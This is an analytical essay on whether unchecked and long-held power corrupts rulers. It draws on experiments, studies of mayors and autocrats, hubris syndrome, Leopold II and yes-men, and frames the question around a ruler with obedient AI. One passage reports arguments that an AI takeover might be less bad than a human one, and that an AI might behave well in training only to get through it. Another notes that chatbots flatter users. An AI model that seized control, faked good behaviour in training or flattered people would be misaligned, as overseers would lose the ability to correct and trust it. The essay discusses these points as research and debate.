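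Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell expected people who felt powerful to care less about their reputations, which would help explain why such people behave badly. They tested this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* Preregistered means that they published their plans before collecting data, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. In the first two studies, neither writing about a memory nor a word-based method made people feel significantly more powerful. An improved version of the memory task did so in the third, but people who felt powerful still cared about their reputations as much as the others did.

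Zhu and colleagues found no overall effect, and better ways of creating power would probably not have revealed a large general loss of kindness. About six in ten of their results came from memory tasks and similar weak methods, but experiments that gave people roles or resources also produced an average close to zero, at −0.10 compared with −0.03 for the memory tasks.

Fraud is another problem. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data in many of his studies, co-wrote papers on power. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, posted on an internet forum, advises readers to check or discard any paper connected with him. The experiments by Kipnis and by Bendahan and colleagues do not depend on his work.

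### What an hour of power leaves out

Most of these experiments end within an hour or so. Foulk and fellow researchers instead studied people at their real jobs, making them feel powerful on some days and not on others. On the powerful days, participants reported more abusive behaviour towards their co-workers and felt that their co-workers had been ruder to them. A ruler who also became quicker to see rudeness in others might take ordinary criticism for disloyalty, as the prime minister did when she came to see petitions as ingratitude. But the study relied on people's own reports, each covering a single working day.

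The stakes were also small. Leaders in the first Swiss experiment took home between $12 and $21. Someone who would take a few dollars from an anonymous classmate might be horrified to let a province starve, while a person who would never bother to cheat for so little might do terrible things to keep control of a country.

The experiments also measured behaviour much more than values. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that leaders changed their moral perspectives after "a taste of power", but they polled the students on what a responsible leader should do before the game and not again afterwards. Some leaders may have taken the money while still believing it was wrong, in which case their values had not drifted.

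The results also don't show how the effects of power add up over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ruler loses 10% of her concern for others on taking office and then never changes again, while another loses 1% of her remaining concern every year. After one year, the first has 90% of her concern left and the second has 99%. After 300 years, the first still has 90%, but the second has about 5%. Researchers relying on a laboratory experiment would wrongly conclude that the first ruler was the more dangerous one, and only a record of people who had held power for decades could begin to correct that mistake.

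## What long tenure does to office-holders

Muammar Gaddafi was a young reformer when he took over Libya in 1969. By the time rebels overthrew him 42 years later, he had come to personify the abuses he once opposed. Many long-serving rulers have similar biographies. The better studies of office-holders find that people often behave worse when they stay longer or when nobody can vote them out, but most of the evidence suggests that this is because they have new opportunities and face fewer penalties, rather than because their values change.

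### Why long-serving leaders are hard to study

Suppose a researcher finds that mayors in their fourth term take more bribes than mayors in their first. Time in office may have made them greedier, or mayors who were greedy from the start may last longer because bribes pay for their campaigns. Voters may also have thrown out the worst offenders, in which case the comparison would understate any corrupting effect of tenure. The town may also have grown richer over those terms, leaving more to steal.

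An experiment could show what long tenure does to mayors by keeping a random half of them in office for another ten years and replacing the rest, with the same salaries, elections and laws for everyone. No country would agree to this, so economists look for events that approximate it, such as very close elections. When a sitting mayor wins or loses by a handful of votes, luck largely decides whether the town keeps its mayor or gets a new one. Researchers can then compare the two groups of towns, a method known as regression discontinuity.

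Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only a change in behaviour. To detect a change in values, a researcher would have to offer veterans and newcomers the same choice, with the same potential gain and risk of punishment, and see whether they chose differently.

### Italian mayors and their contractors

Coviello and Gagliarducci, in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied how Italian mayors bought roads, schools and other public works, using records of 28,058 auctions that 3,878 towns ran between 2000 and 2005. Firms bid by offering a percentage discount on an official price, so a smaller winning discount means the town pays more.

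In the close elections, keeping the same mayor for one more term reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by 5.7%. It also made the same firm about 26% more likely to win repeatedly. The town paid only about 3,400 euros more on an average contract of 540,000 euros.

A second test used a March 1993 reform that limited Italian mayors to two terms but did not count terms begun earlier. Mayors first elected just before the reform could therefore be re-elected twice, while those first elected just after it could be re-elected only once. Comparing the two groups gave similar results. Because the reform made some mayors reach their limit in their second term and others in their third or later, Coviello and Gagliarducci could also separate the effect of long tenure from the effect of being unable to run again.

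Coviello and Gagliarducci think the higher prices under experienced mayors more likely reflect collusion, which takes time to develop, than a deliberate choice to pay more for better firms. The works finished later under these mayors, and the mayors also paid more for ordinary goods and services, whose quality varies less. A contractor can't safely offer a bribe to a mayor he has just met, because the mayor might report him. After eight years of working together, each knows what the other will agree to. New mayors were also more likely to replace the official who supervised the auctions, which would break up any existing arrangement.

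If this is right, a mayor in her second term may be no greedier than in her first, but has met more people willing to help her cheat. The finding is good evidence that tenure changes opportunities, but weak evidence about a ruler with obedient AI, who could take whatever she wanted from the treasury without accomplices.

### Brazilian mayors and the fear of losing office

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing their use of federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can seek re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, compared first-term and second-term mayors across 476 towns and found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less, a difference of about $55,000 per mayor.

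Second-term mayors had held power longer and also didn't face re-election, and either could explain why they stole more than first-term mayors. To separate the two explanations, Ferraz and Finan looked at first-term mayors who had already run a town some years earlier. If experience of power were the cause, these mayors should have stolen about as much as the second-term mayors. Instead, the second-term mayors stole more by 3.8% of the audited money, a slightly wider gap than the 2.7% in the full sample.

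They also looked at violations that voters would hardly notice, such as skipping the competitive bidding for a clinic that was built. First-term and second-term mayors committed these about equally often. A mayor who had stopped caring about the rules would presumably commit more of these too. The gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors was large in towns without local media but small where local media could report on the mayor.

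All this suggests that first-term mayors hold back because they want votes. Ferraz and Finan acknowledge that they can't rule out some learning over time. The veterans had been out of the mayor's office for years and may have lost their contacts or their bad habits. When the comparison also included people who had just served as local legislators, the gap was 2.7%, which could have been due to chance.

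Their theoretical model explains how behaviour can change so much while character stays the same. It assumes that some mayors are honest and never take bribes. A dishonest mayor in her first term takes a bribe only if

r > δ(μ + E)

Here r is the size of the bribe, μ is the average bribe she can expect in a second term, and E is the value she puts on holding office. She multiplies both μ and E by δ, a number below 1, because the second term lies in the future. Suppose, with invented figures, that μ is $60,000, E is $40,000 and δ is 0.8. In her first term she will refuse any bribe up to $80,000, because taking it would make her lose the next election. In her second term she has no further election to lose, so she accepts every bribe. She would therefore refuse $50,000 in her first term and accept it in her second, even though she is equally dishonest in both.

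If nobody can remove a ruler, the right-hand side is zero from the first day. In this model, a dishonest ruler would then start stealing at once, and an honest one would never steal. But Ferraz and Finan assumed that characters are fixed, so their model can't show that rulers' characters stay fixed.

Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) re-tested the original result in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to read 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. Over the whole period, auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors, but the number of cases and the share of money involved did not differ significantly. The original result held for 2003 and 2004, nearly disappeared from 2005 to 2012, and returned strongly from 2013.

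Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions may be part of the reason. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000 or 2012, and a mayor who fears a criminal conviction has a reason to behave whether or not she can run again. Another reason may be that the fast-growing Workers' Party recruited new candidates in a hurry and screened them badly, which would have made first-term mayors worse.

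Either way, there was almost no gap for eight years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few more years in office reliably make people dishonest. It also suggests that courts can restrain politicians when voters can't, but the prime minister who controls her country through AI wouldn't have to fear either.

### Zambian politicians and returned favours

Only one of these studies comes close to measuring what office does to a person when the temptations are the same. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark et al., 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won an election with others who had narrowly lost, using games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to repay what others do for you. Those who held office were more reciprocal. Winners had no more to gain from the games than losers, so new opportunities are a poor explanation, and office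 itself seems to have changed how these people treated others.

It is less clear that winning office made the politicians worse. Politicians who return favours can strike compromises and keep promises to voters, but they are more reliable partners in bribery. The comparison also can't show whether winning made the winners more inclined to return favours or losing made the losers less inclined to.

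If politicians pick up this habit because they constantly need one another's votes, a ruler who needs nobody would have no reason to acquire it. She might also lose it if she already had it, and feel no debt to the people who helped her into power. This is a guess, since every politician in the study depended on other people.

### Autocrats and economic growth

Some autocrats rule for decades, so they are a closer comparison than mayors to a ruler who holds power indefinitely, but the evidence about them is weaker. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) uses yearly data for 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Forty leaders ruled for more than 20 years, and 12 of them for more than 30. Each additional year in office was associated with annual economic growth about 0.13 percentage points lower, which adds up to about 2.6 points after two decades.

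These leaders' time in office was not randomly assigned. The statistical method allowed for growth affecting investment, trade, schooling and inflation, but it assumed that growth does not affect years in office. A leader who takes over in a crisis will often enjoy a recovery in the early years, so later growth will look poor by comparison even if he governs no worse. Tenure could also look less harmful than it is, because bad economies bring leaders down and those who last may have been lucky.

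Jones and Olken studied deaths in office, which avoids most of these problems. They found no sign that longer tenure did more harm, but they had so few deaths to study that they could have missed a modest effect.

The harm from long tenure was greatest in single-party states and newly independent countries, and did not appear in oil-producing countries. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that an oil state can fund itself without squeezing the rest of the economy, and that the effects of oil prices hide those of policy. An oil-rich ruler could therefore become much worse without any change in the growth figures, and so could a ruler whose economy ran on AI.

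In this version of their paper, Papaioannou and van Zanden attribute the decline to subordinates who hide bad news and to the ruler's shrinking time horizon, which would not affect a ruler who did not age. In the published version (2014), they also propose a "winner effect", a change in the dictator's personality. Only the winner effect would be value drift, and growth figures can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

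If each year in office lowered annual growth by another 0.13 percentage points, growth would be 39 points lower after 300 years, which would destroy any economy within a few years. The trend must therefore flatten out at some point, but no ruler has held power long enough to show where.

Grier and Munger (2006) found a different pattern when they measured the age of the regime instead of the leader's time in office. Across 134 countries, economic growth in autocracies rose until the regime was about 35 years old and then fell. A regime can go through several leaders in that time, so both results may be right. If so, autocracies may benefit from several decades of stability but still suffer when one leader stays too long.

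### How power becomes personal

Many dictators begin as the leader of a group, such as officers who carried out a coup together. Papaioannou and van Zanden describe how such a ruler gradually gets rid of independent colleagues and relies on relatives and others he trusts. In their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*, the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz treat this as bargaining. The colleagues can limit a dictator only while they can credibly threaten to remove him, and each time he takes some of their power without being punished, their threat becomes less credible.

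Suppose a leader can be removed by five votes on a council of nine generals. He sacks one general over a scandal and gives the seat to his brother-in-law. The other eight may grumble, but five of them can still remove him, so it hardly seems worth a fight. After he has replaced four this way, the remaining five can remove him only if they all agree. Once he replaces a fifth, the remaining four can't remove him. The generals would see the same sequence of events whether he had wanted this from the start or had a plausible reason each time.

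*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) estimates how much such a concentration of power slows economic growth. It compares personalist regimes, where one person or a small elite holds power, with autocracies in which a party, a legislature or the army limits the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with such limits and 1.37% in personalist regimes. Over 50 years, one extra percentage point of yearly growth makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise be.

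The pattern held when the researchers used other definitions of autocracy and personal rule and allowed for each country's recent economic history. They still urge caution about cause and effect. Their main measure sorts regimes into types, so it can't track how a leader gradually accumulates power. They cite Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as rulers who have recently removed checks on their own power.

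They link the slower growth to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. A change in the ruler's values could produce all of these, but so could the loss of limits on his power alone. A factory owner who knows that the ruler could seize his factory tomorrow may not expand it, even if the ruler is honest and doesn't intend to seize anything.

Commanding the AI systems would give the prime minister more personal power on her first day than Putin or Xi gained by removing checks over many years.

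### Hubris syndrome

The most direct claim that long tenure changes a leader's personality comes from psychiatry. Bookforum's *Is Political Hubris an Illness?* recounts that in 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatry professor, proposed that some leaders develop a disorder they named hubris syndrome. Owen told The Psychologist that it affects people who have no mental illness and whose personalities could have seemed normal before they gained power.

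Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome, and a leader needs at least three for a diagnosis. Seven are also symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder, and five are unique to hubris syndrome. Leaders with these five identify with their country so completely that they see its interests and their own as the same. They may speak of themselves as "we", and they feel certain that history or God will vindicate them. They act restlessly and recklessly, and their conviction that a plan is morally right leads them to neglect its cost and the chance that it will fail. The prime minister who at 120 can't imagine the country without her in charge would show at least the first symptom, identifying with her country.

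Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of US presidents and British prime ministers and judged that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed hubris syndrome. Other cases were harder to decide. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, Owen saw hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he also had bipolar disorder, so power may not have been the cause. The Psychologist reports that Owen and Davidson considered political arrangements such as term limits the best hope of preventing the syndrome.

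The neurologist Peter Garrard and colleagues, including Owen, later looked for signs of the syndrome in what Thatcher, Blair and John Major said in office. Major was the comparison because he had not received the diagnosis. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often the longer he was in office. Word counts leave less room for bias than impressions of character, but three prime ministers are a very small sample. A leader may also say "I" more often because he has more decisions of his own to defend.

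The main objection to the diagnosis is that it relies on hindsight. Owen and Davidson knew how each career had ended, and their best-known cases are famous for failures, such as Chamberlain's deal with Hitler and Blair's war in Iraq. If Hitler had kept his word, historians might now admire Chamberlain for ignoring his critics. Owen himself says, in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, that hubris is essential to taking risks, which makes it even harder to tell a sick leader from a bold one before the outcome is known. A fairer test would have psychiatrists diagnose leaders from anonymous records of what they said and did before anyone knew the outcome, and then check whether the diagnoses predicted disasters.

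Even if the syndrome is real, it may not involve a lasting change in values. Owen (2010) said in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* that it tends to fade as the person loses power, and that he and Davidson did not know exactly how it relates to narcissistic personality disorder. A leader who regains her sense of proportion a year after leaving office probably kept many of her old values throughout. But the prime minister at 355 has never left office, and her subjects would have to live with the symptoms for as long as she ruled.

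## Whether completely secure power would corrupt or improve a ruler

The leaders in these studies all had something to fear, such as an election, a coup or a criminal trial. A ruler with secure power would not. In 2026, two writers on AI safety published a debate about how that would affect her. Seth Herd argued that most such rulers would treat people well and become better over time. His opponent, who writes as cousin_it, argued that their subjects would probably suffer. The two exchanged drafts about ten times over a month and still disagreed. Neither collected new data, so the debate is most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

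### Herd's case for secure power

Herd makes his case most fully in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that power corrupted past rulers largely because they could lose it. A king's enemies might torture him and his family to death if he lost the throne, so he had good reason to crush anyone who looked like a threat. Rulers also hurt people for money or land, and out of ignorance. In one example, a Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev he could triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

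Herd also discusses the last decades of Russian serfdom. Nobles could have made their serfs' lives easier by taking less from them, but this would have cost the nobles money, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced ruin. Herd admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example is more useful as an illustration of his argument than as evidence for it.

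On this argument, obedient, superintelligent AI would remove these motives. The ruler would have no rivals, the AI would produce wealth without her subjects' labour, and it could warn her before a foolish plan caused a famine. How she treated people would then depend only on what she wanted for them. Herd thinks the vast majority of people, including most of those labelled psychopaths, wish others more good than ill. A ruler with even mild goodwill would tell the AI to make everyone's life better, because doing so would require almost no sacrifice.

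Finally, Herd expects the ruler to improve. He thinks circumstances shape character much more than people assume, so long years of safety and contentment should make her more generous. She would also have centuries to drop old grudges and rethink bad opinions. He writes that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that her values would become more consistent, which would be terrible if she were cruel to begin with.

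Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%. He counts an outcome as good if both the people living in it and many thoughtful people today would approve of it. He gives almost no probability to a lasting mediocre future because he doubts that a ruler would stick with one forever. These figures are his own judgements, and he says he found almost no other close analysis of the question.

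Herd does not want anyone to have this power, and would prefer that nobody built superintelligence until people understand it better. But he thinks one ruler would be less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons. cousin_it would rather spread AI widely, because he expects defences to improve along with weapons. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also favours many powerholders over one. It estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a near-ideal future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do.

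### How much kindness abundance would require

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a point similar to Herd's in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He writes that bad people often behave badly because it gets them something else they want. Someone who already leads the world and has every material comfort has less to gain by mistreating others, so may act more morally once their power is secure.

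One objection is that people never feel they have enough. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people in rich countries keep striving for more wealth and share little of it with strangers. The commenter mentions a common model in which satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction. In this model, an extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer, but it always matters a little.

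That model can show how much goodwill Herd's argument needs. Suppose the prime minister divides all her country's wealth between herself and 50 million subjects, and chooses the division that gives the highest value of

log(R) + w × (the sum of log(s) over all subjects)

Here R is her own wealth, s is the wealth of one subject, and w is how much she cares about a subject's satisfaction compared with her own. Another dollar adds 1/R to her satisfaction, and taking it from a subject subtracts w/s. She stops taking when the two are equal, which leaves each subject with w times her wealth (s = wR).

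Suppose w, the ruler's concern for her subjects, is one billionth, an invented figure for a very selfish ruler. Her subjects would together receive about 4.8% of the country's wealth, which would mean starvation in today's economy. But if AI had made the country 1,000 times richer, the average subject would be about 48 times as rich as now. If her concern then shrank to 5% of its original level over 300 years, her subjects would still be about two and a half times as rich as people are today.

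So abundance could protect people's standard of living through a great deal of value drift, but it would not improve the ruler, whose values steadily get worse in this example. The model also covers only wealth, and a rich subject may have no vote and no right to criticise her. If w were zero, she would leave her subjects nothing. If it were negative, she would spend resources to hurt them, and abundance would make that as easy as helping them. cousin_it adds that an overlord with resources to spare might prefer to spend them on new creatures designed to please him.

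A reader of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* compared Herd's argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that someone who would torture people for a small profit is already evil, and that taking away the profit doesn't change that. Herd replied that most powerful people still have more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer be a factor.

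The reader may well be right about such a person's character, but Herd's argument about wealth works for almost any ruler whose w is above zero. A more serious problem is that rulers want some things that only other people can provide. The reader mentions rape, and Herd thinks sexual exploitation of serfs was probably not rare. However rich a ruler is, a particular woman may refuse him, and he would have the power to ignore her refusal.

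### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute and less accountable their ruler's power was. He imagines a department head who is ruder to the junior clerk than to the senior one. His main historical example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and also personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908.

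Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled both at the same time. In Belgium, he had to work with an elected parliament, although at first only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a huge public works programme to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law that banned the employment of children under 12. In the Congo, he needed only the support of the men he paid to run it. They forced villagers to gather rubber and whipped, mutilated or killed those who brought too little.

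Herd replies that Leopold did this for the rubber money, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need. The history in Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021) fits this well. The Congo was expensive to hold until the pneumatic tyre appeared in 1890 and demand for rubber soared. In 1892 Leopold gave two companies, in which he was the majority shareholder, the sole right to collect rubber across large areas. The companies demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks and tied their European agents' pay to production. To prevent waste, soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used. An estimated 10 million people, about half the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. The companies left in 1906, when the rubber had nearly run out and criticism in Europe was growing.

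However, money can't explain why Leopold treated Belgium and the Congo so differently. Working conditions in Belgium's coal mines and factories were appalling, and he supported laws to protect the workers there. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to the number of supporters a ruler needs. A ruler who needs broad support has to govern in ways that benefit most people, while one who relies on a small group can pay that group and rob everyone else.

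Racism could also explain Leopold's atrocities in the Congo. To test this, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese dictator who took over the country in 1965 and also relied on a small group of supporters. Mobutu stole enormous sums and was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. This suggests that a ruler can do terrible things in the Congo without being racist, although Leopold's racism may still help explain why far more people died under him.

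Leopold had something to gain by exploiting people in both countries, but only the Belgians could push back effectively. A ruler with obedient AI and enormous wealth would face no pushback but might also have little to gain, so neither country shows how such a ruler would behave. cousin_it suggests the Native Americans as a closer case, because the early United States did not need their labour. But settlers wanted their land, so they had a motive that Herd expects abundance to remove. Herd points out that most people treat their pets and children kindly, but people usually choose to have them, and a ruler may not have chosen her subjects.

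Bueno de Mesquita also thinks the Congo came closer than Belgium to showing the real Leopold, because he could rule the Congo however he liked, while in Belgium he had inherited a constitution that limited his power. If so, Leopold's values need not have drifted, since power let him act on values he already had. His case is therefore weak evidence that unchecked power changes a ruler, though it is strong evidence that such power is dangerous for subjects.

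### Rulers who hurt people out of conviction

Herd says that every historical example he has come across involved suffering inflicted mainly for practical reasons. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by contrast, counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion, the Second World War and the killings under Stalin and Mao. It defines fanaticism as complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Making a ruler wealthy and safe would not remove this motive.

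Intentional killings are a better guide than accidental deaths to how a ruler with competent AI advice would behave. Accidental deaths are weak evidence of what a ruler wants, and the advice would prevent most of them. This weakens a reply Herd could make, that dictators have killed far more people through mismanaged famines than through malice. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that Hitler spared some people because he needed their help, and that with unlimited power he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

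David Althaus, in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, warns that fanatics may think it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and may count almost everyone outside their movement as a wrongdoer. A fanatical ruler might love her followers and have a negative w for everyone else.

A ruler's goodwill might not protect his subjects, even if he hates no one. cousin_it imagines a well-meaning overlord who forces gay people into conversion therapy because he believes it will help them. This ruler passes Herd's test because he wishes people well, but his subjects would still suffer, and his sincerity might make him harder to stop.

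### Davidson on human and AI takeover

Tom Davidson thinks secure power might improve a ruler's behaviour, but he still fears that a human who took over the world would be worse than an AI that did so. He expects the kind of person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy). Humans may also hurt people out of sadism or revenge, which he thinks AI is less likely to do. A human ruler may make disastrous mistakes too, such as mishandling threats from an enemy, though following good AI advice could prevent most of these.

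Herd's estimates could change greatly if sadistic people are more likely to gain power. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but accepts that they are over-represented among the powerful. If the true figure is 1% and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the chance of a sadistic ruler is about 9%, near the top of Herd's range for very bad outcomes. If they are fifty times as likely, the chance is about one in three. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and it probably depends on how the ruler gets power. The prime minister received her power from parliament, so selection for ruthlessness may have been weaker than in a coup.

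Davidson expects AI to be nicer than humans on average, because evolution and everyday life often reward humans for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and harmless. If an AI seized power, its training would clearly have failed. But Davidson thinks the training might have failed mainly at teaching the AI to accept human control, and that the AI might still have fairly good values. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

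He concedes that future systems may do most of their learning on tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software, which reward success more than kindness. Some commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that an AI with bad goals might behave well during training just to get through it, so good behaviour may reveal little about what it would do with power. Others thought AI more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, because most human rulers want love, fear or respect from other people and so need other people to exist. One added that a terrible human regime could still improve, whereas extinction is permanent.

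### Comfort and complacency

Critics of Herd's argument doubt that comfort makes people better. One argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which people rarely seek out. When people are unhappy with their lives, they often try entertainment and shopping first, and start working on themselves only when these stop helping. A ruler with superintelligent AI might never run out of distractions. The same critic imagined a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, faces challenges only on request, and so might never grow up. A ruler of 55 has already had an ordinary upbringing, but she could avoid difficulty just as completely from then on.

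Herd's essay suggests that a ruler safe from attack would still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd thinks the ruler would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. People may well learn more from criticism when they don't feel threatened by it. But this ruler could safely ignore his critics, and in experiments people who felt powerful paid less attention to others' opinions.

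When the critic raised complacency directly, Herd answered differently. He said that he doesn't expect anyone's values to change, and that an average person's existing goodwill would produce good results when combined with great power and intelligence. This may support his prediction that most people would live well, but it doesn't support his claim that secure power improves the ruler, and it includes no safeguard in case power makes her worse.

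### The wish for admiration

Many people who are already safe and well off still worry about what others think of them. Another commenter made this point to Herd and suggested that a dictator would try to control culture to stay admired. Althaus similarly thinks that zero-sum contests for status, in which one person can rise only if another falls, could become more common as scarcity declines. AI could give the prime minister almost any material good, but only one person can be the most admired in the country.

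Herd accepts that this is a real concern, but replies that losing face is much less frightening than torture and that the simplest way for a ruler to be popular is to give people what they want. He would tolerate some vanity, such as a weekly public holiday in the ruler's honour for a thousand years. The finding that powerful people tended to be more generous when others could see them gives him some support, though it is less reassuring about prisoners whose treatment nobody sees.

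A ruler could also get admiration by force. Herd says that making everyone think highly of the ruler need not be very harmful in itself, though he doubts it would satisfy someone who wanted real approval. But he also calls directly controlling people's thoughts obviously evil, and many people would count forced admiration as thought control. Some rulers may also be content with fear, which dictators have often used to get obedience.

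AI companions might weaken a ruler's need for approval. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* predicts that AI could be funnier, friendlier and more interesting than human company. If so, a lonely ruler might stop caring what her subjects thought of her. She would then have less reason either to frighten or to please them.

### A ruler who never asks to improve

Herd finds it hard to believe that someone would choose a dull or bad future and never change their mind over centuries. His critic takes this to mean that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for help in becoming wiser, which would add up to near certainty over a long enough reign. But the critic points out that the ruler might first make a request that rules out any such change, such as asking the AI to make her permanently content or to remove her ability to doubt her religion.

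Let e be the chance each year that she begins good reflection, meaning reflection that would really improve her values. Let d be the chance each year that she makes a change that rules it out for good. If neither happens, she faces the same chances the next year. The probability P that reflection comes first is therefore

P = e + (1 − e − d) × P

which gives P = e/(e + d). If e is 1% and d is 2%, reflection comes first with a probability of one third. The table shows what happens as the reign goes on.

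| Years in power | Reflection came first | She ruled it out first | Neither has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 300 | 33% | 67% | less than 0.1% |

A longer reign makes it more certain that one of the two will happen, but it can't raise the chance of reflection above a third. That chance depends on the ratio of e to d, so slowing everything down by halving both doesn't help. Herd would probably say d is tiny, because he thinks rulers will be reluctant to give up the freedom to change their minds. If d were only 0.01%, reflection would come first 99% of the time. The formula shows what the two sides disagree about, but it can't settle who is right because nobody has measured either number.

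The chances may also change during the reign. Suppose the prime minister never rules reflection out, so d is zero, but she becomes more set in her ways and e halves every 20 years. If e starts at 1%, the chance that she ever begins good reflection is only about one in four, even if she rules forever. Complacency alone could therefore prevent her from improving.

The ruler's character probably matters too. One participant in a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that "pure conquerors", who want power but aren't devoted to a cause, would in principle be open to reflection, whereas fanatics would not. A fanatic who is certain of being right may have an e close to zero from the start.

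## Advisers who flatter, human and artificial

Even a ruler who is open to changing her mind needs someone to tell her when she is wrong. Human subordinates often don't, because they do better by agreeing with whoever decides their pay and promotion. Today's chatbots flatter too, largely because developers train them on what users like. A superintelligent adviser could be far more honest, but an obedient one would probably stay honest only as long as the ruler wanted it to.

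### Prendergast's yes-men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"*, a 1993 paper by the economist Canice Prendergast, models flattery in the workplace. A manager asks a worker to find something out but can't check his answer directly. She compares it with her own rough estimate and pays him more the closer the two are. This gives him a reason to work hard, because her estimate contains some truth and good research tends to bring his answer nearer to it. But he can get nearer still by finding out what she thinks and shifting his report towards it.

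Suppose an official surveys the farms and expects a harvest of 6 million tonnes, too little to keep people from going hungry. According to gossip in the ministry, the prime minister expects 10 million. He gives the gossip three-quarters of the weight and his own survey one-quarter, and reports 9 million. In another year, he might expect 9 million from his survey, hear that the prime minister expects the same, and again report 9 million. The prime minister doesn't know what gossip he heard, so she can't tell the two reports apart.

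The official shades the figure because of the way she pays him, so he need not be a coward or a habitual liar. If she paid him the same whatever he reported, he would have no reason to shade the figure, but he would also have no reason to visit the farms. An employer in Prendergast's model therefore has to give up some honesty to get some effort.

The prime minister can check her officials' harvest forecasts in the autumn, and she could pay the officials according to their accuracy. She has no such test for whether she was right to postpone the election. An adviser could flatter her for 300 years about what she owes her subjects without anyone catching a mistake.

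### The dictator's dilemma

A dictator's subjects have stronger reasons to hide their opinions than a manager's staff do. The more they fear him, the less he can learn from what they tell him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma and set it out most fully in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A loyal general and one planning a coup will both praise the dictator, so he can't tell from their praise who supports him. Wintrobe argues that dictators deal with this partly by overpaying the supporters they most need, who then have a lot to lose if the regime falls.

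Obedient AI would make the dilemma much less dangerous for the ruler. If robots guard her, she has little need to know which generals support her. AI could also estimate public opinion from private messages, although people who suspected this would be careful about what they wrote.

But she would also lose a reason to find out what people think. A dictator who fears a revolt will pay spies to report complaints about bread prices, and may then lower them. The prime minister could be completely safe and have no idea that her subjects find her rule unbearable.

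### The Ryazan meat campaign

In May 1957, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would soon catch up with the United States in meat, milk and butter per person. Economists had told him that catching up in meat would take until 1975, and he made fun of them in his speech, so every regional party chief knew which answer he preferred.

Alexei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, promised that the region would triple its meat deliveries to the state in a single year, from about 50,000 tonnes in 1958 to 150,000 in 1959. To keep the promise, farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding animals along with their beef cattle. Officials took animals that farm families had kept for themselves, and the region bought more from neighbouring regions. In December Ryazan announced that it had met the target, and Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. The following year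 the region delivered only about 30,000 tonnes, because it had killed so much of its livestock. Larionov died in 1960, apparently by suicide.

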